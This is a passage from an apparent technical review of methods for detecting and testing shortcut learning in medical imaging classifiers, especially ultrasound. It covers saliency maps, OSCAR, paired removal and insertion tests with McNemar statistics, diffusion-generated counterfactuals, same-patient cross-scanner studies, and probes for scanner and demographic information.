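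The researchers tested this on photographs of horses and zebras, adding a watermark to a random corner of some zebra pictures. They trained several networks with different shares of watermarked zebras and computed LRP maps for each on the same test images. The watermark began to stand out in the maps once 15% of the zebra pictures had one, or about 7.5% of all the training pictures. Test accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%, so the maps revealed the problem earlier than accuracy did. However, the researchers had put "watermark" on the list of 12 named parts themselves. The experiment therefore shows that the method can detect a rare cue someone already suspects, but not that it would find one nobody had listed.

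The researchers also tried the method on ordinary photographs, including pictures of people climbing, diving and fishing. A network trained on pictures with typical backgrounds gave more weight to rock and water than one trained on more varied pictures. They didn't test the method on medical images.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, describe a method called OSCAR that compares the maps of three models. To use it in ultrasound, an auditor who suspected a scanner shortcut would need:

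- the model under test, which predicts the diagnosis;
- a model trained to predict the scanner;
- a reference model trained to predict the diagnosis from data in which every scanner has the same share of diseased patients.

The software divides each map into regions and ranks them by average credit. For each model, it then takes the median rank of each region over the test set. If the tested model relies on the scanner, its ranking should resemble the scanner model's even after accounting for what both share with the reference model's ranking. OSCAR measures this remaining resemblance with a partial correlation. It predicts the tested and scanner models' rankings from the reference ranking, then calculates the correlation between the two sets of prediction errors.

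The researchers tested OSCAR on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain MRI scans, each time training the tested model on data in which the label was closely tied to the person's sex. In the face and X-ray data, only 50 of 10,000 training images broke this pattern. The partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97. As the researchers increased the share of images that broke the pattern to 40%, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces, as expected if it reflects reliance on the shortcut.

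OSCAR also includes a significance test that shuffles the regions and checks how often chance would produce a correlation as high. Shuffling treats neighbouring regions as independent, but Grad-CAM's coarse maps give neighbours similar values, so the test probably overstates how certain the results are.

Ultrasound would be a harder case for OSCAR, because the method relies on a given region showing roughly the same thing in every image. This is nearly true of faces and chest X-rays. In an ultrasound image, an organ's position depends on the probe angle and depth setting, though the text around the sector stays in much the same place.

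OSCAR produces one map for the whole dataset, which can hide a shortcut that affects only some of the images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the three-way comparison separately for each image. Each image gets one map of regions that match the suspected shortcut and another of regions that match the intended task. The software then groups images with similar pairs of maps, using eight groups in the main experiments.

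The researchers tested the method on faces, birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, chest X-rays, microscope images of lymph nodes, and photographs of skin lesions. In the X-rays, the shortcut maps tended to highlight the breast shadow or areas below the lungs, while the task maps highlighted the lungs. Some groups had much higher error rates than others. When the researchers used the groups to pick the riskiest 20% of a new set of images, that 20% accounted for well over 20% of the model's errors, so the method could help an auditor decide which images to examine first.

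Like OSCAR, it requires someone to name the suspected attribute in advance, and the experiments covered one attribute at a time. The maps are also easy to misread. A region scores highly when the tested model and the attribute model both rank it higher than the reference model would predict, or both rank it lower, so a highlighted area may be one neither model uses much.

### Explanations in terms of anatomy

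A concept-based explanation attributes a model's prediction to features a clinician would recognise rather than to pixels. *A Cognitive Explainer for Fetal ultrasound images classifier Based on Medical Concepts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents one for networks that identify standard views of the fetal abdomen, head and femur. Sonographers identify the abdominal view, for example, by finding the stomach bubble, the umbilical vein and the spine.

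The software first divides the image into small patches of similar pixels and uses Grad-CAM to exclude areas that seem irrelevant. It then identifies structures using sonographers' rules about position, shape, brightness and texture, such as that the stomach bubble should be oval and dark. The structures become points in a graph, and the lines between them represent their relationships. A second network identifies the view from this graph, and the explanation shows how much each structure and relationship contributed.

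Wang and colleagues used 5,286 images from one hospital in Shenzhen and 230 from another. They removed the sonographers' annotations so the model wouldn't learn from them, and also removed manufacturers' logos and scanner controls. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the study didn't test whether the method could expose a shortcut.

The design would make that difficult anyway. The explanation is built only from anatomical structures, so a caliper can't appear in it. It also describes the second network, not the original image classifier. The original classifier supplies the description of each structure, and that description may include the scanner's texture. If the second network recognised the view partly from the grain inside the stomach bubble, the stomach bubble would appear in the explanation as the reason.

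Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) avoids the first of these problems because the user can choose any concept to test, but the user has to think of that concept first. For example, an auditor who suspected that calipers were a shortcut could collect images with and without them, find the direction in the network's internal features that separates the two sets, and measure how sensitive the diagnosis is to movement in that direction.

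### Maps that would look much the same for another model

An explanation of a model should change if the model changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned. Grad-CAM passed the test, but the maps from some other methods, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed. Those methods mostly trace the edges in the image, and edges often coincide with the object a viewer expects to see highlighted.

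A saliency map that passes this test depends on the model, but it can still fail to reveal a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted artificial cues in images and trained models that demonstrably relied on them. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective for a user who didn't know what the cue was, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some saliency methods also wrongly suggested that models relied on a cue when they didn't.

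Clark and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether explanation methods highlight a watermark because the model has learned to use it or simply because it stands out.

They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version, using different random splits and starting weights, and tested every network on all three. The table shows the average AUCs.

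| Training images | Tested with watermark on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested with no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark tied to dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The first row shows shortcut learning, because the AUC fell sharply when the watermark stopped being a clue. The networks in the second row did about equally well on all three versions, so they seem to have learned not to rely on the watermark.

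If maps reveal what a model has learned, the first group's maps should give the watermark much more credit than the second group's do. To check, the researchers made two copies of each test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps with five methods, including LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. In all three groups of networks, the watermark's location got about twice the average credit when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent.

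The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in credit, depending on the method. Whether a network had learned to use the watermark as a clue or treat it as irrelevant explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark received the most credit in networks trained without watermarks. A simple edge-detection filter, which involves no trained model, also highlighted the watermark.

The researchers then reversed the brightness scale, so that high numbers meant dark pixels instead of bright ones. The photographs contained the same information, and the retrained networks were about as accurate as before. But LRP-ε and one other method now gave the watermarked area less credit than the same area without a watermark, while LRP-αβ, another version of LRP, still gave it more. The credit therefore depended partly on how large the pixel values were.

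A second experiment used photographs of animals and vehicles, and changed the brightness of whole images instead of adding a watermark. Four of the five methods assigned more importance to brightness in brighter images, regardless of what the networks had learned about it.

Calipers and typed labels are bright and sharp-edged against a grainy grey background, so these methods would probably highlight them even in a model that had learned to ignore them. In the ovarian tumour study by Jung and colleagues, heat maps highlighted marks that probably hindered the model rather than giving it a shortcut. Clark and colleagues describe a related case where a model uses the pixels of a mark to infer what lies underneath. An explanation method would be right to attribute some of the prediction to the mark, but removing the mark wouldn't harm the model.

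Integrated gradients, one of the five methods, can instead miss dark structures. It multiplies the prediction's sensitivity to a pixel by the difference between that pixel's value and its value in a reference image, which is often black. With a black reference, a black pixel gets no credit, however much the prediction depends on it. In ultrasound, the inside of a cyst and the shadow behind a gallstone are black or nearly black, and both can be important evidence.

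It is also hard to tell from a saliency map that a model relies on the absence of something. When the watermark was associated with dogs and always appeared in the same place, its absence was as informative as its presence, yet the maps assigned only average importance to the empty area. Maps of an ultrasound model that treated unmarked images as benign might likewise fail to highlight the area where a mark would appear.

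### A scanner's texture has no location

Saliency maps attribute a model's output to particular pixels, but they don't show which property of those pixels the model used. Suppose one model diagnoses breast lumps from their shape, and another recognises the scanner from the grain inside the lump. Both could produce maps centred on the lump, with nearly all the attribution inside the sector, and a clinician would find both maps reassuring.

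The 2026 study by Achara and colleagues included lymph-node images, where the suspected shortcut was the medical centre, and skin photographs, where it was the source of the picture. The researchers note that such cues can be spread across an image in its staining, colour, resolution or texture, and may be hard to isolate by region.

Their results for the lymph-node images fit this. They covered the eighth of each image that best matched the shortcut and ran the model again. If the shortcut had been confined to those areas, covering them should have narrowed the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups of images. Instead, the gap widened by 9.7 percentage points with one type of network and 7.9 with another. The researchers don't consider these masking tests conclusive, because covering part of an image makes it unlike the training data.

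A high share of saliency inside the anatomy is evidence against reliance on the text around the sector. It provides almost no evidence about whether the model relies on the acquisition signature, because its texture appears inside the anatomy too.

### The case for using maps

A saliency map can be right to highlight a watermark. In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, the networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.898 on clean images and 0.871 when half the images had a watermark. The watermark disturbed their predictions, so a map of what affected the output should highlight it. This reasoning is weaker for the networks trained with the watermark on half the images of each animal. The watermark barely affected their AUC, but their maps highlighted it almost as strongly as the maps of the networks that used it as a shortcut.

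Another defence is for auditors to compare maps from different models instead of interpreting one map alone. Hinns and Martens used the same watermarked test images for every network, so the watermark was equally conspicuous each time. The watermark's rank still rose with the share of watermarked training images, which must reflect a difference between the networks.

This is hard to reconcile with the finding that watermarks received the most credit in networks trained without them. Several differences between the experiments could explain the discrepancy. Hinns and Martens put watermarks only on zebras, which made the watermark a more reliable clue than it would be with an 80:20 split. They also ranked the watermark against other named parts instead of measuring its credit against the image average, and they used a different version of LRP. Neither study shows which of these differences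 matters.

The strongest evidence that maps contain real information about a model comes from using them to change it. In the OSCAR study, Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of regions that matched the shortcut and increased that of regions that matched the task. For one face network, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When the researchers shuffled the map so that it marked the wrong places, accuracy averaged 21.1%. On chest X-rays, the same procedure raised accuracy in the worst group from 25.9% to 30.3% for one network and lowered it from 34.6% to 33.4% for another. The researchers suggest that it worked less well on X-rays because the signs of fluid around the lung, which the model was meant to detect, vary in position between images. Ultrasound findings also vary in position, so the X-ray results are probably the better guide to how the procedure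 would perform on ultrasound.

Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or occlusion, and they used only one type of network, with each explanation method at its default settings. Their result is therefore not direct evidence against the Grad-CAM maps in many ultrasound papers, but it gives no reason to expect Grad-CAM to do better. Their design would be easy to repeat in ultrasound, with calipers on most malignant images, on half of the images in each class, or on none.

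### What a map can justify

An auditor has good reason to suspect a shortcut if calipers get several times the average credit across a test set, and much less in a comparable model trained on images without them. The next step is to run the model on the same images with and without the calipers. In the thyroid study by Yao and colleagues, the heat maps pointed to the calipers, but it took this comparison to show how much the detector depended on them.

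A saliency map that highlights only the anatomy gives an auditor a reason to test other cues before the on-screen text. The model could still be relying on the scanner's image texture, the operator's choice of frame or the absence of a mark, so a hospital shouldn't accept such maps as evidence that the model uses no shortcuts.

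## Which targeted tests show that a prediction depends on a suspected cue?

A prediction depends on a cue if changing the cue, and nothing else, changes the prediction. Saliency maps and dataset audits can help identify cues to test. The tests in this section change one cue at a time and run the model again without retraining it. Isolating a cue is difficult because almost every way of changing it also changes something else in the image.

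### Removing the cue

In a paired removal test, a developer runs the model on each test image with and without the suspected cue and compares the outputs. Differences between patients can't explain a change in output, because the test compares each image only with itself.

Editing images is a better test of whether a model relies on marks than comparing marked images with ones that operators happened to leave unmarked. Unmarked images tend to be of lower quality, as in the fetal data of Mikolaj and colleagues, so even a model that ignored marks would probably do worse on them. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) add in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* that a performance gap between the two groups can't identify the cue. If pacemakers and text markers tend to appear on the same X-rays, either could be responsible.

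Painting out the marks solves this problem, but the traces it leaves can spoil a removal test. They can change the predictions of a model that never used the marks, which produces a false alarm. They can also preserve the cue, because two smudges at the edges of a lump still show where the calipers were. A model that relies on calipers may then give the same answer as before, in which case the test will miss the shortcut.

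A control edit tests whether the prediction changed because of the editing itself rather than the loss of the marks. The developer uses the same method to paint out an equal area that holds no mark, then runs the model a third time. The control patches should have the same shape as the marks and lie on similar tissue. Because calipers sit at the edge of a lesion, a patch on another stretch of that edge would be a better control than one in the black background, which would alter the image too little. Repeating the control with patches in several random places shows how much their position matters.

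To check whether the cue survived the painting, which the control edit doesn't reveal, the developer can train a small network to tell images with painted-out marks from images with control edits. If the network succeeds on new patients, the position of the marks is probably still detectable. A better option is to avoid painting by asking operators to save a clean copy of each frame before they add anything. The thyroid study by Yao and colleagues also avoided painting, because its clinicians added marks to copies of clean images.

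### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests a breast lesion model on 200 marked images from 200 patients. The numbers are invented.

| Edit | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Change in accuracy | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks painted out | 24 | 4 | −10.0 points | 14.3 |
| Equal area without marks painted out | 6 | 5 | −0.5 points | 0.09 |

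McNemar's test uses only the images on which the model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If an edit had no real effect on accuracy, changes in the two directions would be about equally common. With b changes for the worse and c for the better, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

For the painted-out marks, the statistic is (24 − 4)² / 28 = 14.3. By chance alone, it would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of tests and reach 14.3 or more in about 2 of every 10,000.

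The control edit changed 11 answers, so painting does disturb the model, but the changes almost cancelled out. Painting explains about half a point of the loss, and the missing marks explain most of the other 9.5. But one significant result and one insignificant one don't prove that the two edits have different effects. The developer should compare them directly by applying the same formula to the images that the model gets right after one edit and wrong after the other.

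The size of the loss matters more than the p-value, which depends heavily on the number of images. In a test on 20,000 images, 140 changes for the worse and 80 for the better would give a statistic of 16.4, higher than in the example, although accuracy would have fallen by only 0.3 points. In a test on 20 images, three changes for the worse and none for the better would give 3.0, which isn't significant, although accuracy would have fallen by 15 points. A confidence interval shows both the size of the loss and the uncertainty. With n images, the approximate 95% interval for the loss is

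(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n,

which in the example runs from 5 to 15 points.

The direction in which answers change can reveal a dependence on a cue even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose that painting out the marks had made 14 correct answers wrong and 14 wrong answers correct. Accuracy would be unchanged and McNemar's statistic would be 0. But if the 14 new errors were cancers that the model now called benign, and the 14 new correct answers were benign lumps that it had previously called malignant, all 28 answers would have changed from malignant to benign. This would mean that the marks had been pushing the model towards a diagnosis of cancer. A developer should therefore report the changes separately for each diagnosis. Reporting the change in the model's score also helps, because a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 may leave the answer unchanged.

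### Adding and swapping marks

An insertion test adds the cue to images that lack it, to check whether the cue can change the model's answer when the anatomy stays the same. For example, a developer could add calipers to unmarked images of benign lumps and see whether the cancer scores rise. A removal test instead checks whether the model needs the cue to reach its answer.

The added marks have to look real and be in realistic places. To train one of their mark-removal networks, Mikolaj and colleagues used software that identified real marks by their yellow colour and pasted them onto cleaned images at random positions. Random positions are enough to test whether the presence of a mark alone matters, but a model that uses calipers to locate a lesion might not respond to calipers in the wrong place. A suitable control is a shape as bright and sharp-edged as a caliper but with no clinical meaning.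 If it changes the scores as much as a caliper does, the model is probably reacting to any unfamiliar bright object.

Swapping a cue tests whether its content affects the prediction. A developer might replace the typed word "femur" with "head" on a femur image, or exchange the backgrounds of two heart views, as Bransby and colleagues did during training. If the prediction changes to match the new text, the model relies on the text. But a new background may not match the sector, for example in its depth scale. To measure the effect of such mismatches, the developer can also swap backgrounds between images of the same view. Only the additional effect of swapping between different views is evidence of a shortcut.

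The frozen-frame test of Lin and colleagues, described earlier for fetal organs, is an insertion test that needs no image editing. The model's outlines fluctuated while the sonographer added the marks, so running a model on every frame could show which mark affects its output, such as the typed label or the second caliper. The main risk is that something else changes on the screen at the same time. Freezing an image may bring up a menu, placing a caliper may display a measurement, and video compression may slightly alter the picture. The developer should include a few frames between the freeze and the first mark to see how much the output varies without any marks.

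### Hiding the anatomy

A developer can also keep the cue and hide the anatomy by running the finished model on images with the sector covered. This tests whether that model still responds to what remains visible. Training a separate model on the cue alone instead shows how well the cue could predict the diagnosis.

A model must give an answer even when the ultrasound sector is covered, so calling every covered image benign may only reflect its default. It is more informative to check whether its scores still vary with the true diagnosis. If the AUC on covered images is 0.75, something outside the sector is influencing the scores in a way that tracks the disease. An AUC near 0.5 is weaker evidence that the model ignores such cues, because a fully covered sector is unlike anything in the training data and may disrupt the model so much that it stops responding to the text as well. Replacing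 every sector with the same ordinary scan of a healthy patient hides the original anatomy with less disruption.

### Changing gain, depth and zoom

A model can use brightness as a shortcut if one clinic sets the gain higher than another. According to *Ultrasound Scatterer Density Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks by Exploiting Patch Statistics* (2020), tissue with more scatterers (the tiny structures that return echoes) looks brighter when the machine's settings are fixed, but changing the settings also changes the brightness.

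The simplest test changes the saved images. *US-JEPA* (2026) tests ultrasound models on images with three increasing levels of blur, lost contrast and added speckle. *UltraPIPS* (2026) uses a generative network to change the depth, sector width, rotation and position of heart images in steps. As the rotation increased, a segmentation model still recognised the heart chambers but made more errors. Changing images in steps is useful because a smooth change in the model's response is less likely to be an accident than a single jump.

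Edits to saved images only imitate the scanner's controls. Software can't restore detail lost in areas that the scanner has drawn as pure black or pure white. Enlarging a picture doesn't reproduce the change in focus and line spacing that may come with a new depth setting. A more faithful test is to hold the probe still and change one control between two recordings, as Matthias and colleagues did with B-lines. Their results also show the main risk, that a new setting can change a real sign of disease along with the look of the image. Zoom raises a similar problem because it makes a lesion look larger, and a model that isn't given the scale may treat size as evidence.

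A model that loses accuracy on blurred or darkened images is fragile, but it may not be using a shortcut. Testing for a shortcut requires predicting which way the model's scores will move when the suspected cue changes. If most cancers in the training data came from a clinic that used high gain, a model that relies on gain should give benign images higher cancer scores when the gain is raised, and malignant images lower scores when it is lowered. A model that is only sensitive to unusual brightness would be more likely to produce both false positives and false negatives after either change.

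### Generated counterfactual images

Some cues are hard to remove or add by hand. Painting out a biopsy needle, for example, means inventing the tissue behind it. A neural network can instead generate a counterfactual, which is a realistic version of the image with one feature changed. Weng and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate counterfactuals for chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions and faces, but not for ultrasound images.

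A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. In training, software mixes each image x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

The value of ᾱₜ falls as the step number t rises, so the image gradually disappears into the noise. The network learns to estimate the noise at each step. Once trained, it can work backwards from a noisy image to a clean one.

To remove a pacemaker from an X-ray, the method of Weng and colleagues works as follows:

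1. Software adds noise to the X-ray up to step 160 of 400, which hides the detail but keeps the general layout.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise one step at a time. At each step, it estimates the finished image, and a second network trained to recognise pacemakers determines which changes would make a pacemaker less likely. The software adjusts the image in that direction, with a penalty for departing from the original.
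3. In the second half of the process, the software compares the estimate with the original. It keeps the changes where the two differ clearly and restores the original everywhere else.

This step does not use the diagnostic model under test. The developer then runs that model on the original and the new version, as in any other paired test.

To check whether the method could measure reliance on a shortcut, the researchers trained three networks to detect an enlarged heart and varied the share of diseased patients in the training data who had pacemakers. The table shows how much each network's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed when the researchers removed or added a pacemaker.

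| Diseased training images with a pacemaker | Average size of change, ignoring direction | Average change when removed | Average change when added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.36 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| 75% | 0.15 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| 50% (balanced) | 0.12 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

The test found the strongest reliance in the network with the most biased training data, as it should. The balanced network (last row) had no reason to use pacemakers, but its scores still changed by 0.12 on average. Increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, so the changes were probably side effects of the editing. Someone who looked only at the size of the changes might conclude that this network relied on pacemakers too.

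Removal and insertion can also give very different results. In a second experiment, the networks detected collapsed lungs, and the suspected cue was a chest drain. For the network with the most biased training data, adding a drain raised the score by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. A developer who tested only removal would have concluded that the network hardly used drains.

The generator can alter anatomy by accident because it learns from data that contain the same correlations. If most images with calipers show cancers, a generator that learns to remove calipers may also smooth the outline of the lump and make it look benign. The diagnostic score would then fall because of this change to the lump, and testers would wrongly attribute the drop to the removal of the calipers. Weng and colleagues tried to prevent this by training the network that recognises the cue only on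 diseased patients, so that it couldn't confuse the cue with the disease. Restoring the original pixels outside the edited area also helps. Weng and colleagues still show cases where the method changed more than intended.

That second protection works only for a local cue. A scanner's texture covers the whole image, so a generator that makes an image from scanner X look like one from scanner Y has to change nearly every pixel and cannot keep any of the anatomy fixed. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* likewise describes counterfactual test images as valuable for localised objects such as medical devices but hard to adapt to scanner type.

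In *Diffusion-based Iterative Counterfactual Explanations for Fetal Ultrasound Image Quality Assessment*, Pegios, Lin and colleagues (2024) wanted to show sonographers how a poor image of the fetal head could look better. They removed text and calipers, then used a diffusion model to edit the whole of each poor image until a classifier that separates standard from non-standard views labeled it standard. Their method repeats the edit five times because one pass changed the images too little.

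The edits changed the anatomy in the images. A standard head view should show two brain structures, the thalamus and the cavum septi pellucidi, and leave out the posterior fossa at the back of the skull. The generator added the first two to images that lacked them and removed the third. These changes served the study's purpose, because a better view cuts through different structures. In a test for a scanner shortcut, they would invalidate the result, because the diagnosis could change in response to the anatomy.

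The amount of noise also matters. Pegios and colleagues normally added noise up to step 120 of 400. At step 200, the anatomy of the head changed or the method produced adversarial examples, which fool a classifier without showing a meaningful change. A specialist in fetal medicine preferred the edited version in 41 of 50 pairs, but the researchers had drawn these pairs from cases in which an automated quality score had already improved. That preference also doesn't establish whether the added structures matched the real fetus.

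Developers who use generated counterfactuals for ultrasound should include a null edit, in which the generator adds and removes the same amount of noise without any instruction to change the cue. A clinician who doesn't know which version is which should also check the anatomy. For calipers and text, ordinary painting with a control edit is simpler and has fewer ways to go wrong.

### The same patient on two machines

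The most direct way to test for dependence on a scanner is to scan the same patient on two machines and run the model on both sets of images. Comparisons between manufacturers, such as the kidney results in *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement*, usually involve different patients, so they can't separate the effect of the machine from differences between the patients.

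Two scans of one patient are never identical, even on the same machine. *Autonomous robotic ultrasound scanning system* notes that the reproducibility of freehand ultrasound varies with the operator, body part, settings and equipment. A review, *Deep learning in renal ultrasound*, cites a segmentation model whose Dice score differed by 5% to 7% when different doctors scanned the same patient. A good study would therefore scan each patient twice on each machine, with one operator and in random order. The difference between machines matters only to the extent that it exceeds the difference between repeat scans on the same machine.

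Recent studies of this kind have nearly isolated the scanner's effect. The largest is the 2025 Glasgow study *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients*. One sonographer scanned each of 867 patients with suspected heart failure on a Philips handheld device and then on a full-size GE machine on the same day, and the same AI software analysed both scans. Its ejection fractions differed from expert readers' by an average of 5.2 points for the handheld scans and 4.2 for the full-size ones. This suggests a small difference between machines, but each average includes only the scans that the software could measure, so the two averages may cover different patients.

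The failures are more informative. The software produced an ejection fraction for 77% of the full-size scans but only 61% of the handheld ones, while human readers produced one for 77% and 76%. The software's success therefore depended more on the type of machine than the readers' did. It may have needed clearer images, which would be a weakness but not a shortcut. The order of the scans could also have contributed, because the handheld scan always came first and the sonographer may have found better views the second time.

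A much smaller study shows that many things other than the scanner can produce a gap. In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026) trained a network on hospital images to measure fetal heads and ran it on images from a $1,350 handheld probe. The same sonographer also measured each fetus on a hospital machine that day. The network's average error was 2.34 mm on new images from the original hospital dataset. On the handheld images of 18 fetuses, its measurements differed from the hospital measurements by an average of 16.12 mm.

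Much of the difference between the network's measurements and the hospital's didn't come from the network. Hand tracings of the skull on the handheld images also differed from the hospital measurements, by 10.44 mm on average. The network's error relative to the tracings was 10.48 mm. In the ten cases where the sonographer also measured the head on the handheld image, the sonographer's two measurements of the same fetus differed by 14.38 mm, more than the 12.69 mm difference between the network and the hospital.

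The way the software resized the images had an even larger effect. The handheld images were tall, and the network needed wide ones. Squeezing them to fit compressed the head by a factor of about 2.3 in one direction and raised the error from 16.12 mm to 49.45 mm. A hospital that tested the network this way might have blamed the probe for errors caused by the resizing.

Gao and colleagues excluded ten of their 28 traced images because the tracing and the hospital measurement differed by more than 10%, which they took as a sign that the record belonged to a different image. The differences fell into two separate groups, which supports this explanation, but excluding the largest differences also makes the agreement in the remaining images look better. They also didn't report the network's readings of the hospital images of the same fetuses, which would have shown the scanner's effect more directly.

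Human measurements on both machines provide a reference for judging the model's. In *Reliability and Inter-Device Agreement*, one assessor measured the thickness of two thigh muscles with a handheld scanner and a conventional one, without AI. The average differences were 0.06 and 0.07 cm, and the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.98 for both muscles. If a model's measurements of the same muscles differed much more between the machines, anatomy would be unlikely to explain it. Some other measurements are less consistent across machines. *Practical guidance for echocardiography for cancer therapy-related cardiac dysfunction* warns that heart strain measurements can vary between manufacturers, and advises using the same make of machine for a patient's repeat examinations where possible.

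If a model scores the same lump differently on two scanners, its output depends on how the images were made. To link the difference to a shortcut, the developer has to check which scanner gives higher scores and compare that with the training data. If scanner X produced most of the training images of cancer, a model that relies on the scanner should give the same lump a higher cancer score on X than on Y. If the scores are equally likely to be higher on either scanner, poor image quality is a better explanation.

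### Phantoms and repeated processing

Scanning a phantom avoids the effects of a patient's movement and breathing, and a mechanical arm can hold the probe in the same position for every machine. But a phantom contains no disease, and a diagnostic model may give unusual outputs on artificial tissue. Phantoms are therefore better suited to testing measurements, such as the diameter of a cyst, than diagnoses.

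Work on other kinds of images shows how to choose the machines and report the results. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) used CT scans of one phantom from 13 scanners and found that scans from machines by the same manufacturer resembled each other more, so comparing two machines from one company is an easy test. *SCORPION* (2025), a study of microscope images, compared a model's outputs for the same tissue across all ten pairs of five scanners. It reports the average agreement and the agreement for the worst pair, because a good average can hide one pair that would give a patient different results.

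Researchers can test whether a model relies on post-processing, one part of the acquisition signature, without scanning anyone twice. *MimickNet, Matching Clinical Post-Processing Under Realistic Black-Box Constraints* (2019) ran 39,200 ultrasound frames through Siemens's post-processing software to get before-and-after pairs for training a network to imitate the software. The same kind of pair would make a good shortcut test. The patient, probe position and echoes are identical, so any change in a model's diagnosis must come from the processing. The test requires access to the scanner's unprocessed data and the manufacturer's software, which most hospitals would have to request.

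## Can a model recognise the scanner or hospital, and does it use that information?

Neural networks can identify the scanner from an ultrasound image almost perfectly. Even a network trained only to recognise anatomy keeps much of this information in its internal features, though its predictions may not depend on it. A model encodes information if another classifier can read it from the model's features, and uses it if changing that information would change the prediction. Few hospitals can test for use by comparing scans of the same patients from two machines, so researchers have also looked for evidence inside the model.

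### Reading the scanner from fetal images

In *Weight Space Correlation Analysis*, Wong, Pegios and colleagues trained a separate image network to predict each of several attributes recorded with their fetal images, such as the scanner and the hospital. They also trained a network to recognise four fetal views (head, abdomen, femur and thorax) and used linear probes to measure how much it had learned about the same attributes.

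A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer calculates the answer from weighted sums of them. To make a linear probe for the scanner, researchers replace the last layer and train only the new one to predict the scanner. The features don't change, so the probe can succeed only if they already contain information associated with the scanner.

| Attribute | AUC of a network trained on the attribute | AUC of a probe on the view classifier |
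|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 0.998 | 0.914 |
| Pixel spacing | 0.941 | 0.882 |
| Hospital | 0.909 | 0.770 |
| Year of the scan | 0.887 | 0.756 |
| Gestational age | 0.821 | 0.800 |
| Mother's body mass index | 0.654 | 0.641 |
| Mother's age | 0.520 | 0.508 |

The view classifier kept nearly all the available information about gestational age, which makes sense because the fetus changes as it grows. It lost some information about the scanner and more about the hospital. Predictions of the mother's age were close to chance in both columns, so the method doesn't detect every attribute tested.

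If each hospital owns different scanners, a probe can predict the hospital by recognising the scanner. *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (2026) describes a similar problem in heart images from three datasets. Manufacturers were harder to tell apart than datasets, and images from GE machines did not form one group. The GE images in the CAMUS dataset stood out mainly because they came from CAMUS. A probe trained on pooled public data might therefore appear to recognise a manufacturer when it has learned to recognise a dataset.

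### Age, sex and race in heart ultrasound

Models can also predict patients' traits from ultrasound. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks on heart videos after removing everything outside the sector. They trained one set of networks on 99,909 videos from Stanford and tested it on other Stanford patients and on patients from Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles.

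The AUC for sex was 0.93 at Stanford and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai. The average error for age was 7.4 years at Stanford and 9.3 at Cedars-Sinai. Race was harder to predict, with AUCs for identifying Black, Asian and White patients between 0.71 and 0.74 at Stanford and between 0.63 and 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai. A network trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart had AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.60 on other patients there.

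Age and sex affect the heart's structure, but the usual ultrasound measurements differ little by race. Duffy and colleagues therefore suspected that the networks predicted race through confounders. They tested this by changing the share of men among White and non-White patients in the data. When the two groups had the same share of men, the AUC for race was 0.57. It rose towards 0.84, the AUC for predicting sex, as the White group approached all men and the non-White group all women. The test data must have had the same link between sex and race, because sex would otherwise not have helped predict race.

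The experiment shows that a network can predict race through sex, but not that the original networks did. Matching the groups by sex lowered the AUC only from 0.59 to 0.57, so sex explained little of the original result. A cue-only model gives better evidence that other confounders could explain it. This model used only the patients' other diagnoses, such as diabetes and kidney disease, some of which are visible in the heart. It distinguished White from non-White patients with an AUC of 0.62, similar to the video network's result.

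Tests of whether a model can recognise the scanner are open to the same confusion if a hospital scans its sickest patients mainly on one scanner. Duffy and colleagues couldn't study the scanner's own effect because both hospitals mostly used the same make and model.

### Fingerprints of two machines of the same model

Even two machines of the same model can leave distinguishable traces in their images. The best evidence comes from photoacoustic imaging, which is closely related to ultrasound but sends pulses of laser light into the body instead of sound. Tissue absorbs the light, warms and expands slightly, producing sound waves that an ultrasound probe detects. Both techniques therefore use much of the same receiving equipment and have to turn sound signals into an image. A broken sensor could leave traces in both kinds of image, but uneven laser energy would affect only photoacoustic ones.

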